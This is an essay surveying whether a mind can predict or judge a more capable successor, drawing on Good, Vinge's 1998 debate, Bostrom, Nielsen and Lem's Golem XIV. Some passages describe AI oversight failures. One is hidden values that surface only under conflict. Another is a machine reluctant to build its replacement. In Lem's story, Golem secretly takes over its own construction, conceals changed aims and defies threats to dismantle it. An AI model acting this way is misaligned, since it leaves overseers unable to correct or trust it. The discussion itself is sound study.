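# Can a mind predict or judge a more capable successor?

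## What it means to predict, understand or judge a successor

A successor is a mind or system that is more capable than its predecessor, the one that built it or turned into it. A research team whose program comes to outperform the team at research is a predecessor, and so is a program that writes a better program. Philosophers, logicians, novelists and computer scientists have asked what a predecessor can know about its successor in advance, and whether it can tell if the successor's values are good. A predecessor usually needs the answers before it can watch the successor act, because it has to decide whether to build it.

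### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the best-known reason to expect a whole line of successors. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. Later writers mostly quote the fuller version from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which has four steps:

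1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be a better designer than any human, and could design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine would be a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

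Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The underlying process, in which people or machines use improved systems to make even better ones, is recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need to make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 works because humans built the first such machine, so a designer better than any human designer should be able to improve on it. Step 4 also requires each gain in intelligence to bring enough extra design skill to produce another gain.

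In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses AI for a machine of human-level intelligence, AI+ for one above that level, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent humans as humans are beyond a mouse. A series of systems leads up to AI++, in which each system produces the next and each exceeds the one before by at least some fixed amount δ, greater than zero. Each system in such a series is a stage. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that gains can continue forever and still approach a limit if they keep shrinking, as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1. Chalmers replied that the minimum δ rules out such gains by definition, though he granted that a critic could still doubt whether each system would lead to another.

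Thorstad (2022) doubts that the series will run far. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and that a single slow component can hold back a whole system. For example, if engineers can speed up only nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. He also points out that rapid growth often levels off, as forecasters now expect world population to do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, reported in November 2026 that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks at the AI company Anthropic. That is weak evidence against Thorstad, because a fast year at one company is compatible with his doubt that growth can continue over many orders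 of magnitude. Even if he is right, a predecessor may face one or two successors more capable than itself.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by Anthropic's own count, its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision.

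### Three abilities

Suppose a patient with a bad knee cannot follow his surgeon's reasoning about where to cut and which implant to fit. He can still forecast the outcome, because most people who had the same operation at the same hospital were walking without pain a few months later. After those months, he can judge the result by whether his knee hurts.

To predict another mind is to say in advance what it will do or bring about. To understand it is to grasp its reasons, and to judge it is to assess whether its work or its values are good. A patient can predict and judge a doctor without understanding the doctor's reasons.

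A patient can predict the outcome of a knee operation without being able to predict any of the surgeon's cuts, but the comparison with a more capable successor has limits. The patient's forecast rests on a record of earlier patients, and the first successor of a new kind has no such record. He also judges the result only after the operation, when it is too late to refuse it, and even then he can tell that the knee works but not whether a different implant would have lasted ten years longer.

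People can also understand a result they did not predict. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) mentions a computer proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. A common school proof adds a line from the top of the triangle to its base, but the computer proof needs no extra line. If the top corner is O and the other two are A and B, then OA = OB. The proof compares triangle AOB with the same triangle with its corners listed in reverse, BOA. Two sides and the angle between them match, because OA = OB and the angle at O is the same in both. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angles at A and B are equal. Good thought this proof was better than anything the programmers would have come up with themselves. They had not foreseen it, yet a reader can understand it in a minute and see that it is correct.

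He did not expect machines to remain so easy to follow. In a note to the same essay, he suggested that we would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when it made a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. He thought such decisions were likely in machines that learn by reinforcement, where rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them.

A lawyer can predict a ruling with great confidence and still think it a bad one. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss *stare decisis*, the principle that binds judges to follow past decisions. It lets people write contracts knowing how the courts will treat them, even where the old decision is not the best possible rule.

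Good wrote of machines designed by other machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was declining to predict how the machines would work. Someone who cannot predict that may still be able to forecast what they will achieve. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a stronger claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he quoted Good's argument and held that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable.

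### Ends and means

The patient's forecast also depended on the surgeon wanting him to recover, an assumption he probably never noticed. An equally skilled surgeon who cared most about trying out a new implant could use that skill differently.

Terminal values are what an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. One way to find them is to keep asking why the agent wants something. A surgeon wants a sterile scalpel to avoid an infection, and she wants to avoid an infection so that the patient recovers. If she has no further reason for wanting him to recover, his recovery is one of her terminal values. The scalpel is only a means, so she would give it up without regret if a laser did the job better.

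A capable agent's goals are therefore often a better guide to what it will achieve than its current methods are. A better surgeon has more methods to choose from, so an observer who knows only the old ones will be wrong about how she performs the next operation. But if the observer knows that she wants the patient to walk again, they can still predict that he probably will.

Terminal values are hard to see from outside. A surgeon who wants only a good reputation will operate carefully and visit her patients afterwards, and for years nobody may be able to tell her apart from a colleague who cares about the patients themselves. The difference appears when her reputation and her patients' interests conflict, for example when she has made a mistake that she could hide. An agent's work is therefore easier to judge than its values, because a long run of good work is consistent with more than one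 set of values.

For prediction, it is enough that a machine behaves as if it had motives. Good considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He answered first that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and second that machines might perhaps feel pleasure and pain after all. Someone who knows what a missile homes in on has a fair idea of where it will end up, whatever route it takes and whether or not it feels anything.

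Good's proviso about docility is a condition on the machine's values, but the four steps of his argument concern skill at design and don't show that the condition would be met. In 1959 Good had written that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how. Even if a docile machine told people how to control it, they would have to judge whether its instructions were honest and correct. This would be difficult because the machine, by definition, far surpasses them at every intellectual activity, including checking instructions.

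A machine's values also affect whether it creates a successor at all. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That works only if the machine cares what happens to the machine it will become. Chalmers lists lack of interest in creating successors, or a decision not to, among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion, along with catastrophes and resource shortages.

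### From one successor to many

A predecessor that can assess its immediate successor may be unable to assess a much later one. In a simplified model, intelligence lies on a single scale, each stage is one unit above the last, and any system can reliably assess systems up to three units above itself. Every stage can then assess the next, so no single step looks alarming. But the first stage can assess only the second, third and fourth, and the tenth is nine units above it.

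The first stage could try to rely on a chain of nine assessments, in which it approves the second stage, the second approves the third, and so on up to the tenth. If each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. In practice the errors might well be correlated, which would make later assessments poor at catching an early mistake. If the first stage overlooks a flaw in the second stage's values, the second will judge the third by those values and may count the same flaw as a merit.

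Prediction, understanding and evaluation can fail at different points in a series of successors. Suppose the surgeon trains a better surgeon, who trains a better one still. The patient never understood the first surgeon's reasoning, so he loses no understanding, and he can still tell whether each one repairs knees well. He can no longer judge them once they move on to work whose results he cannot check. Good results also stop being a reliable guide to future behavior if one of the surgeons comes to want something else and repairs knees only while that is useful.

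How well people can judge a successor also depends on the time between stages. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introductory essay, describes a slow case in which some people remain cleverer than machines for fifty years after machines reach average human intelligence. Those people can work with the machines as equals, and test and retest their programming. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the opposite case, in which each AI model speeds up work on the next, so every round leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build another.

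In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece, objects that the company itself draws the line between safety work and capability work. Any fixed interval is also a problem over a long series of models, because people will probably need more time to assess a model the further it is ahead of them.

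## The 1998 debate over Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable

Early in his career, Vernor Vinge proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence to the science fiction editor John W. Campbell Jr. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had meant it as a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", which appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966.

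*If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025) calls Campbell's reasoning silly, because he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison is only partly fair. An author can describe a rocket without knowing how to build one, but has to come up with the clever things that a character who outthinks everyone says and does on the page. The author can still write that the character ended a war in a week without explaining how, so Campbell's objection applies much more to the character's reasoning than to what the character achieves.

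### The 1993 essay

Vinge extended the problem from fiction to forecasting in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in Ohio in March 1993 and published in the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from a computer, a large network and its users, close links between people and machines, or biology.

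Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed the consequences first, because they try to work out in detail what technology will do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place superhuman minds millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the future becomes unknowable. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can test a plan in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

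Vinge thought that a mind like ours that only ran faster would be "weakly superhuman". To explain what "strong superhumanity" would add, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit a problem.

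That led him to doubt that people could predict the new era or evaluate it. He wrote that the era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds that change little and communicate slowly. But he thought some notions of ethics would still apply, and mentioned Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you.

Two phrases people associate with the essay come from elsewhere. Vinge said in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. His critics quoted a comparison of humans with goldfish in 1998, but the animals in the essay are rabbits, robins, chimpanzees and the fast dog. The essay is less fatalistic than those phrases suggest. Vinge wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, although, as with an avalanche, it may be unclear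 which nudge is the right one.

### Several claims under one name

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea examined critically. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity tended to wander too widely to examine any one point. He invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. In September anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

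The commentators first had to settle what they were discussing. One of them, the writer Damien Broderick, passed on three meanings of "singularity" that another, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, had separated:

- The Transcension is a change in which people become something completely different and unknowable.
- The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow.
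- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what happens.

Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because people used it to end discussions, by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity.

Vinge answered that the Wall was part of what he had meant. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, which he supposed had taken it from mathematics. He liked the idea of a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one is needed. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. On this account, reaching a singularity is a reason to look for a better model rather than to give up on prediction.

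The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided Vinge's position into three claims that could be true or false independently. Verticality is the claim that progress will become so fast that a graph of it looks vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far more intelligent than ours will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom took the first two seriously and doubted the third. He thought it unfortunate that some people had included unpredictability in the definition of the singularity, because accepting the definition then seemed to mean accepting the claim.

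Bostrom also pointed out that Vinge's claim is much stronger than the claim that we now know little about the later world, because it means that such knowledge is impossible. If that were true, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we could not anticipate how any present action would affect the world after it. The claim could still be true, even if it is discouraging. But this argument does put Vinge in a difficult position, because the freedom to choose where to start an avalanche is useless to someone who can know nothing about where it will go.

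### Predicting a world from the values that govern it

Bostrom then proposed predicting what a world with superintelligent beings would look like by asking what its most powerful inhabitants would want. He argued that such beings would have very advanced technology, and so a great ability to make the world fit their values. People could influence those values, because they would create these beings or become them.

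He called this the track hypothesis. Each value that might come to govern has an attractor, which is the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. Once events are on the track that belongs to a value, they approach its attractor and end there. In symbols, if V(s) is how good a state of the world s is according to the governing value, and R is the set of states that the governing beings are able to bring about, the world tends towards

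s* = the state in R for which V(s) is greatest.

Suppose an observer gives a 60 per cent chance that the governing beings will care only about pleasure, a 30 per cent chance that they will care only about knowledge, and a 10 per cent chance that they will have some value that nobody intended. If the track hypothesis is true, the observer should also give a 60 per cent chance that the world will end up arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and can reach that estimate without foreseeing any of the inventions along the way.

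The forecast depends on one value winning, or at least having a region of space to itself. The beings that hold this value must also have enough power to reshape the world, and must keep the value as they become more capable. Bostrom was confident that they would keep it. He thought it a mistake to suppose that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and take up a worthier goal, a tendency that might at most be a fact about human psychology. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen, expected superintelligent minds to be better than people at working out what is good. If they acted on their conclusions, their builders' values would be a poor guide to the result.

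The other weak point is the 10 per cent. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could get unintended values by accident, but said this would take a serious mistake. The track hypothesis is much less useful to an observer who thinks such mistakes are likely, because knowing that the values were unintended doesn't identify a particular attractor.

Bostrom said that even an observer who knew the governing value for certain might find it very hard to calculate which physical arrangement contains the most pleasure, and might find it impossible to imagine what the experiences in such a world would feel like. He accepted that, in this last sense, our successors could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop us from usefully predicting much of their behaviour.

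### Limits that no successor can escape

To determine the set R in the formula, an observer also needs to know what a more capable mind could and could not bring about. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, addressed this part of the problem.

Nielsen began by defining an event as predictable, to some degree, whenever we have reason to give different futures different probabilities. Nobody could be certain before the American presidential election of 1996 that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the information available justified a high probability. Ruling out even a few futures is enough for prediction in this sense. If an observer considers ten futures equally likely and then rules out two, the probability of each of the other eight rises from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

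The laws of physics rule out many things, even for a superintelligence. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have strong reasons to think that neither is possible. Bostrom relied on the light-speed limit when he predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

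Nielsen's second example shows how people find such limits. In 1982, two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. So even people with a complete theory of physics could keep discovering what a superintelligence cannot do by working out its consequences.

Nielsen cited a different kind of limit, from computer science. He said researchers had proved that neither an ordinary computer nor a quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A machine could solve it in principle, but even modestly sized cases would require impractical amounts of time and memory.

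Vinge had once suggested, either himself or through one of his characters, that after the singularity people might be able to attain any goal they could state, as long as they could measure success. He now agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain.

An observer can't use limits like these to predict which of the remaining possibilities a successor will choose. Someone who knows relativity can be confident that no successor will send a message into the past, and still have no idea whether it will keep people alive. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in our own society. His argument works best together with Bostrom's, because physical limits narrow the set of reachable states and the governing values then determine which of them comes about.

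### Hanson's fog

Hanson argued that the goldfish comparison wrongly assumes that minds stand on a single ladder of intelligence and that none can understand a mind much higher up. He wrote that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, a capacity humans gained when they acquired general language.

Hanson drew support from theories of language, logic and computation, which distinguish sharply between general systems and restricted ones. A simple pocket calculator can never play chess, but a slow general-purpose computer can eventually run any chess program that fits in its memory. Hanson observed that even very stupid computer programs can understand most things if someone explains them in enough detail. He thought that humans were general enough, and knew enough about minds, to understand a wide variety of possible minds, many of them more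 capable than ours.

Vinge's fast dog fits this argument well. Speed doesn't help the dog because it lacks general language, which people already have. Vinge would be right about strong superhumanity only if there were another threshold above us as important as language. Hanson allowed that the best understanding of future minds might require concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us or that we could never develop them ourselves.

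He added that the limit on how much complexity one person can handle does not apply to humanity as a whole. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, gave the example of the Boeing 747 in the email discussion, from which Hanson later published selected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Sullivan wrote that people already said no one person could fully understand a 747, yet companies build and repair them. He also proposed that all undamaged thinking beings can understand the same things, given enough time.

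Hanson therefore rejected the image of a wall. "I see no sharp horizon", he wrote, and he described our view of the future as fading gradually into a fog of possibilities. In his view, forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, as they always have, but they never suddenly become worthless.

Hanson's argument gives more support to the idea that we could understand a more capable successor than to the idea that we could predict it. Good described a computer's proof about isosceles triangles that readers can easily follow, but the computer's programmers had not foreseen it. Hanson's argument also depends on the successor being willing to explain things to us honestly. And the generality of our minds guarantees only that we could understand eventually, just as a slow computer may be able to run a program but need a thousand years to finish it, when the answer may no longer matter.

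### What an insect knows about people

Hal Finney, a programmer, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the comparison with animals. In a post in the selection by Finney and colleagues, he responded to the common claim that we would understand superhuman minds as little as insects understand us. He wrote that insects probably do not understand anything in our sense, so the comparison has to be about something insects can do. He suggested that evolution has built a simple model of the world into an insect. A butterfly, for example, finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. The fair question is whether that model also works for the humans in the butterfly's world, at the level of detail the butterfly needs.

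Finney thought that butterflies' rule of avoiding large animals worked reasonably well, since some of the humans they meet are trying to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do even better, often to our detriment. They predict almost nothing of what people do, but enough to live alongside us. He concluded that we could expect to work out some simple things about how superhuman minds would behave, without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

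The insect example is less reassuring than it seems. Insects owe their successful habits to enormous numbers of earlier insects, many of which died because they behaved differently. People dealing with the first superhuman mind would have no such history. An insect's habits also work only while people keep doing roughly what they have always done. Cockroaches had not evolved to cope with the first synthetic insecticide, and a new method directed at us by a more capable mind is the kind of thing we would most want to predict.

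### What Vinge conceded

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He observed that most people in earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, while the commentators of 1998 mostly objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

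Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind can understand higher levels in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his own claim, but he wrote that a more level-headed view had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

He described a mind that would fit the level-headed view. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than ours that made decisions using the results of vastly more unconscious work. It would seem to us like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We could perhaps understand what it wanted and why it chose one option over another, but the work that produced the options would be far too large for us to follow.

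Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson thought the real disagreement was now about timing. He expected most thoughtful people to agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge thought a change of that size would probably take only a few years once superhuman machines existed.

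Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years or so without any increase in the speed of human brains. He added that computers had become much faster during the twentieth century without much change in the rate of growth. In a reply to this included in Finney and colleagues, Finney suggested that computers may have little effect on growth until their total power passes some threshold, and that there might have been too little computing power in 1998.

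On 16 September Vinge repeated his two statements and added that they did not specify what the later world would be like. Hanson gave up and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but he did not treat them as part of his concept and, Hanson complained, was unwilling to defend them. A few days later Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen, wrote that he had determined what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. One result was that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans.

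Hanson's complaint is a little unfair, because Vinge had named some signs to watch for. If programmers kept treating the creation of large systems as engineering, planning every step in advance, he would bet that growing complexity would defeat them and that no singularity would come. If they began to get results from unpredictable methods closer to biology, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Today's large neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, fit the second description fairly well. But these signs only help predict whether superhuman intelligence is coming, and Hanson and the others had disputed how much we could know about it once it arrived.

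### What is left of the claim

Vinge later returned to his stronger wording. After retiring from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that he was probably more convinced than most people that we cannot see beyond it, and added that a goldfish could not understand the interview they were having. He was still offering an analogy instead of the argument he had lacked in 1998, and Hanson's reply to it still applied.

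The strong claim, that the future becomes unknowable, is false if taken literally. A single reliable prediction refutes it, and Nielsen supplied several. The mild claim, that superhuman progress would be less understandable than earlier progress, is probably true, but in 1998 it was too vague to test. A test would need some measure of understanding. For example, researchers could record experts' forecasts of what new systems will do and check whether the errors grow as the systems become more capable.

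People could know some of the limits on what a more capable mind can do. If they also knew what it wanted, they could predict roughly what it would bring about, but not its methods, and they could not imagine its inner life. This intermediate claim is better supported than the strong one and more informative than the mild one. Later writers have developed part of it as Vingean uncertainty, which means being less sure of a capable agent's actions but more sure of their outcome. Campbell's letter also fits the intermediate claim, since an author could write about what the amplified human achieved.

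The main difficulty is knowing what the mind wants. On this point, Vinge's 1993 essay contains a better objection to Bostrom than any of Vinge's replies to him. The track hypothesis assumes that someone in the later world holds a value and keeps it. If minds can split, merge and absorb one another, as Vinge expected, it may be unclear whose values an observer should consider, or whether the mind that holds them today will still exist separately next year.

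Vinge had a similar worry about a person who gradually improves into a superhuman mind. He told Kelly that someone who grew a million or a billion times greater would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles the fertilised egg they came from. In the email discussion, Michael Lorrey suggested that the singularity is really a horizon. People see further ahead as their intelligence grows, so those who keep improving never reach it, while those who have not improved may already find them incomprehensible. In his reply of 19 September, which Finney and colleagues include, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon. But he still preferred "singularity", because "horizon" suggests that the same person travels all the way, and he was not sure this would be true after a large enough change.

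## Lem's Golem XIV and the claim that each stage outgrows the last one's understanding

Lorrey's horizon moves with the observer, so even a greatly improved mind would find other minds beyond its horizon. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described a similar idea in *Imaginary Magnitude*, years before the 1998 debate. The book consists of introductions to works that do not exist, and its longest part is presented as the published lectures of a superhuman computer, Golem XIV. Lem published the beginning of Golem's story in Polish in 1973 and the whole story in 1981. An English translation appeared in 1984.

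Lem had been writing about the future of intelligence since the early 1960s, when he wrote *Summa Technologiae*. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* describes it as his attempt at a secular counterpart to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*. Golem's lectures are closer to philosophy than to a novel. They describe in more detail than Vinge or his critics did how a series of minds could lose touch with one another, though they are not evidence about real machines.

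### A strategist that loses interest in war

In Lem's story, the Pentagon and its contractors spend 276 billion dollars on computers meant to take over military strategy. Engineers eventually stop building each generation themselves. New kinds of machine intelligence develop inside the federal computer network at night, when few people are using it, and 65 generations pass in about ten years.

The builders try to settle the machines' values in advance by making loyalty to the national interest and obedience to the President something like instincts. They reason that people can change their opinions but cannot choose to get rid of a basic urge. A professor warns that a capable enough machine could still question every principle it started with and find a way around any it could not openly oppose. Officials ridicule him, and the public calms down when a prototype with "unimpeachable morals"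 resists every attempt to corrupt it. Then Golem XIV tells a meeting of military experts that it has no interest in American supremacy and refuses to change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it.

Golem gradually takes over its own construction without telling anyone. It later compares itself with Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax. The builders rely on tests of less capable machines, from which they can learn little about a machine able to change its aims and not disclose the change.

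The Pentagon's last hope is Honest Annie, an even more powerful computer with a new design. Annie accepts nine months of education, then stops answering questions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology takes in both machines, and Golem gives lectures there.

Golem has to hold back when it talks to people. The fictional editor of the lectures compares it to a trained elephant that must take care not to injure anyone while playing. In the early days it would suddenly become too difficult to follow, which the researchers called its "disappearance". Most of its remarks are still unsuitable for general readers, because they require specialist knowledge or because nobody alive could understand them.

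Golem could try to become more capable, but for now it stays as it is, which it jokingly calls modesty. Some summaries of the book say Golem is waiting so that it can keep talking to people. That reason isn't in the joke, but the delay does let the conversation continue, because people can get nothing from a machine at Annie's level. An afterword dated 2047 reports that Golem, too, has fallen silent, and nobody knows why.

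### Zones of silence

Golem asks its audience to picture a growing human brain as a balloon rising through the sky. Its intelligence increases steadily until it enters a layer of cloud, which Golem calls a zone of silence. There the old ways of thinking stop working, and the new ones do not work yet. The mind either falls apart or comes out above the cloud greatly changed. There are more such layers above, and Golem does not know how many.

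People live below the lowest layer, Golem is above it, and Annie is above the next one. Golem says it finds talking to Annie about as hard as people find talking to Golem. It has tried several times, and it learns no more from Annie's statements than from its own guesses.

Golem could not predict its own next stage either. Before entering the zone of silence, it divided itself into a part to be rebuilt and a part to do the rebuilding. It also prepared a program to revive itself if the attempt failed. Afterwards it realised that the program could not have worked, because nobody can reassemble a mind that has begun to disintegrate in the zone. It concluded that it had succeeded with "more luck than sense". Its predecessor, Golem XIII, had climbed higher and got stuck. The engineers did not understand what was happening and rejected that machine as schizophrenic.

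Lem explains this uncertainty by saying that a mind can describe itself only as well as its present level allows. Planning the next step safely would take a richer kind of description, which the mind can acquire only by taking the step. In Lem's story, people still managed to start the process because they made a kind of embryo that could develop further by itself, instead of trying to assemble a greater mind piece by piece. Good's argument likewise requires only that a designer can produce a better machine, which is sometimes possible without understanding the result.

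Golem compares the zones to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, provided that a mechanical procedure can list its axioms. The comparison is weak because the theorem limits what one fixed set of axioms can prove and does not identify any idea that people cannot grasp. A mathematician can understand a statement that a particular system cannot prove, and can prove it in a stronger system.

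*Stanislaw Lem and a Topology of Mind*, by the literary scholar Thomas Weissert (1992), connects Golem's balloon with the "window of contact" in Lem's novel *Fiasco*. This is the period when two civilisations can communicate, after both have learned to use radio waves or similar signals and before either begins to rebuild its own intelligence. Weissert observes that the outcome of contact in Lem's fiction seems to depend on how large the gap is between the two minds. If he is right, each stage in a series of small improvements might still understand the next, and understanding would fail only between stages further apart.

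### The argument by repetition

Without the balloon and the clouds, Lem's idea is a short argument:

1. Some minds cannot understand other, more capable minds.
2. The same kind of gap can open again above any mind, however capable it is.
3. In a long enough series of successors, distant stages are therefore closed to each other.

Animals are good evidence that some minds cannot understand others. Golem points out that a person can use sign language to present himself to a chimpanzee as a keeper, a runner, a father or a juggler, but never as a priest or an astrophysicist. The chimpanzee may see a hermit on top of a pillar, but nobody can explain to it why he chose to live there.

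The evidence that such gaps repeat is much thinner. The gap between chimpanzees and people does not establish that there is another above people. The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support, because if a gap *can* open above every mind, it follows only that distant stages *may* be cut off from each other. Lem makes this possibility a fact in his fiction by including the zones of silence, but nobody has found anything like them in reality.

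The barrier in Lem's book works in only one direction, so "closed to each other" is also too strong. Golem can model the person it is talking to and predict what that person will think and say a good while later. A more capable stage may completely understand a less capable one without being understood by it.

A single gap in understanding above the human level would be enough to cause a problem for people deciding whether to build a successor. Whether the gap recurs at each later stage matters if they hope to hand oversight to a later, wiser stage. If each stage faces a similar gap above itself, the tenth stage knows more than the first but is no better placed to understand the stages that come much later.

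Lem allows a lower mind some knowledge of higher ones. Golem compares itself to a biologist who knows the history of life on Earth and has to guess about life on another planet. The biologist could not reconstruct the alien animals, but could be almost certain that some major divisions, such as that between plants and animals, would also exist there. In the same way, Golem expects to discover the general laws of how minds grow without knowing what any particular higher mind is thinking about.

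### The reply that minds are universal

In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan disputed the claim that the gap can recur. He imagined a superhuman being who finds every theorem people have proved obvious from birth. It would start far ahead of us and explore further and faster, but he saw no reason why its discoveries should be different in kind from ours. He compared the difference between people and such a being to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, and a difference in kind to that between any computer and a wristwatch. He thought that believing in another difference in kind above us relied on faith, though he admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

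The physicist David Deutsch developed a fuller version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he describes people as universal explainers. Like Hanson, he starts from the fact that a general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. He holds that brains are also physical computers, so a more capable mind can have more speed, more memory or better ideas, but not a fundamentally different ability. People can add speed and memory with technology, and they can learn better ideas. In his view, to say that something is permanently beyond human understanding is to claim that part of the world is inexplicable, which is little better than appealing to the supernatural.

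The argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding it. A clerk with unlimited time and paper could work through every calculation of a superhuman chess program by hand. The clerk would choose superhuman moves but might have no idea why any of them was good. Deutsch can reply that the clerk could also study the calculations and find an explanation for the moves. That may be true, but it does not follow from the universality of computers, and Lem would deny it.

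Golem's position is compatible with much of what Deutsch says. Golem tells its audience that people may "learn without limit, but only in a human way". This is consistent because an unlimited process can still leave things out. Someone can list even numbers forever and never reach an odd one. To refute Golem, a defender of universality has to show that human learning covers everything, not only that it never ends.

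Suppose a person can understand a successor only after adding so much memory and speed that most of their thinking takes place in the new parts. Deutsch would say that this person has learned something, much as people already do by using pen and paper. Lem would say that the person has become a later stage and that the original person never understood the successor. Deutsch seems right about small additions. With very large ones, the question is whether the same person would still be there at the end, which Vinge doubted.

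### Ideas that a mind cannot form

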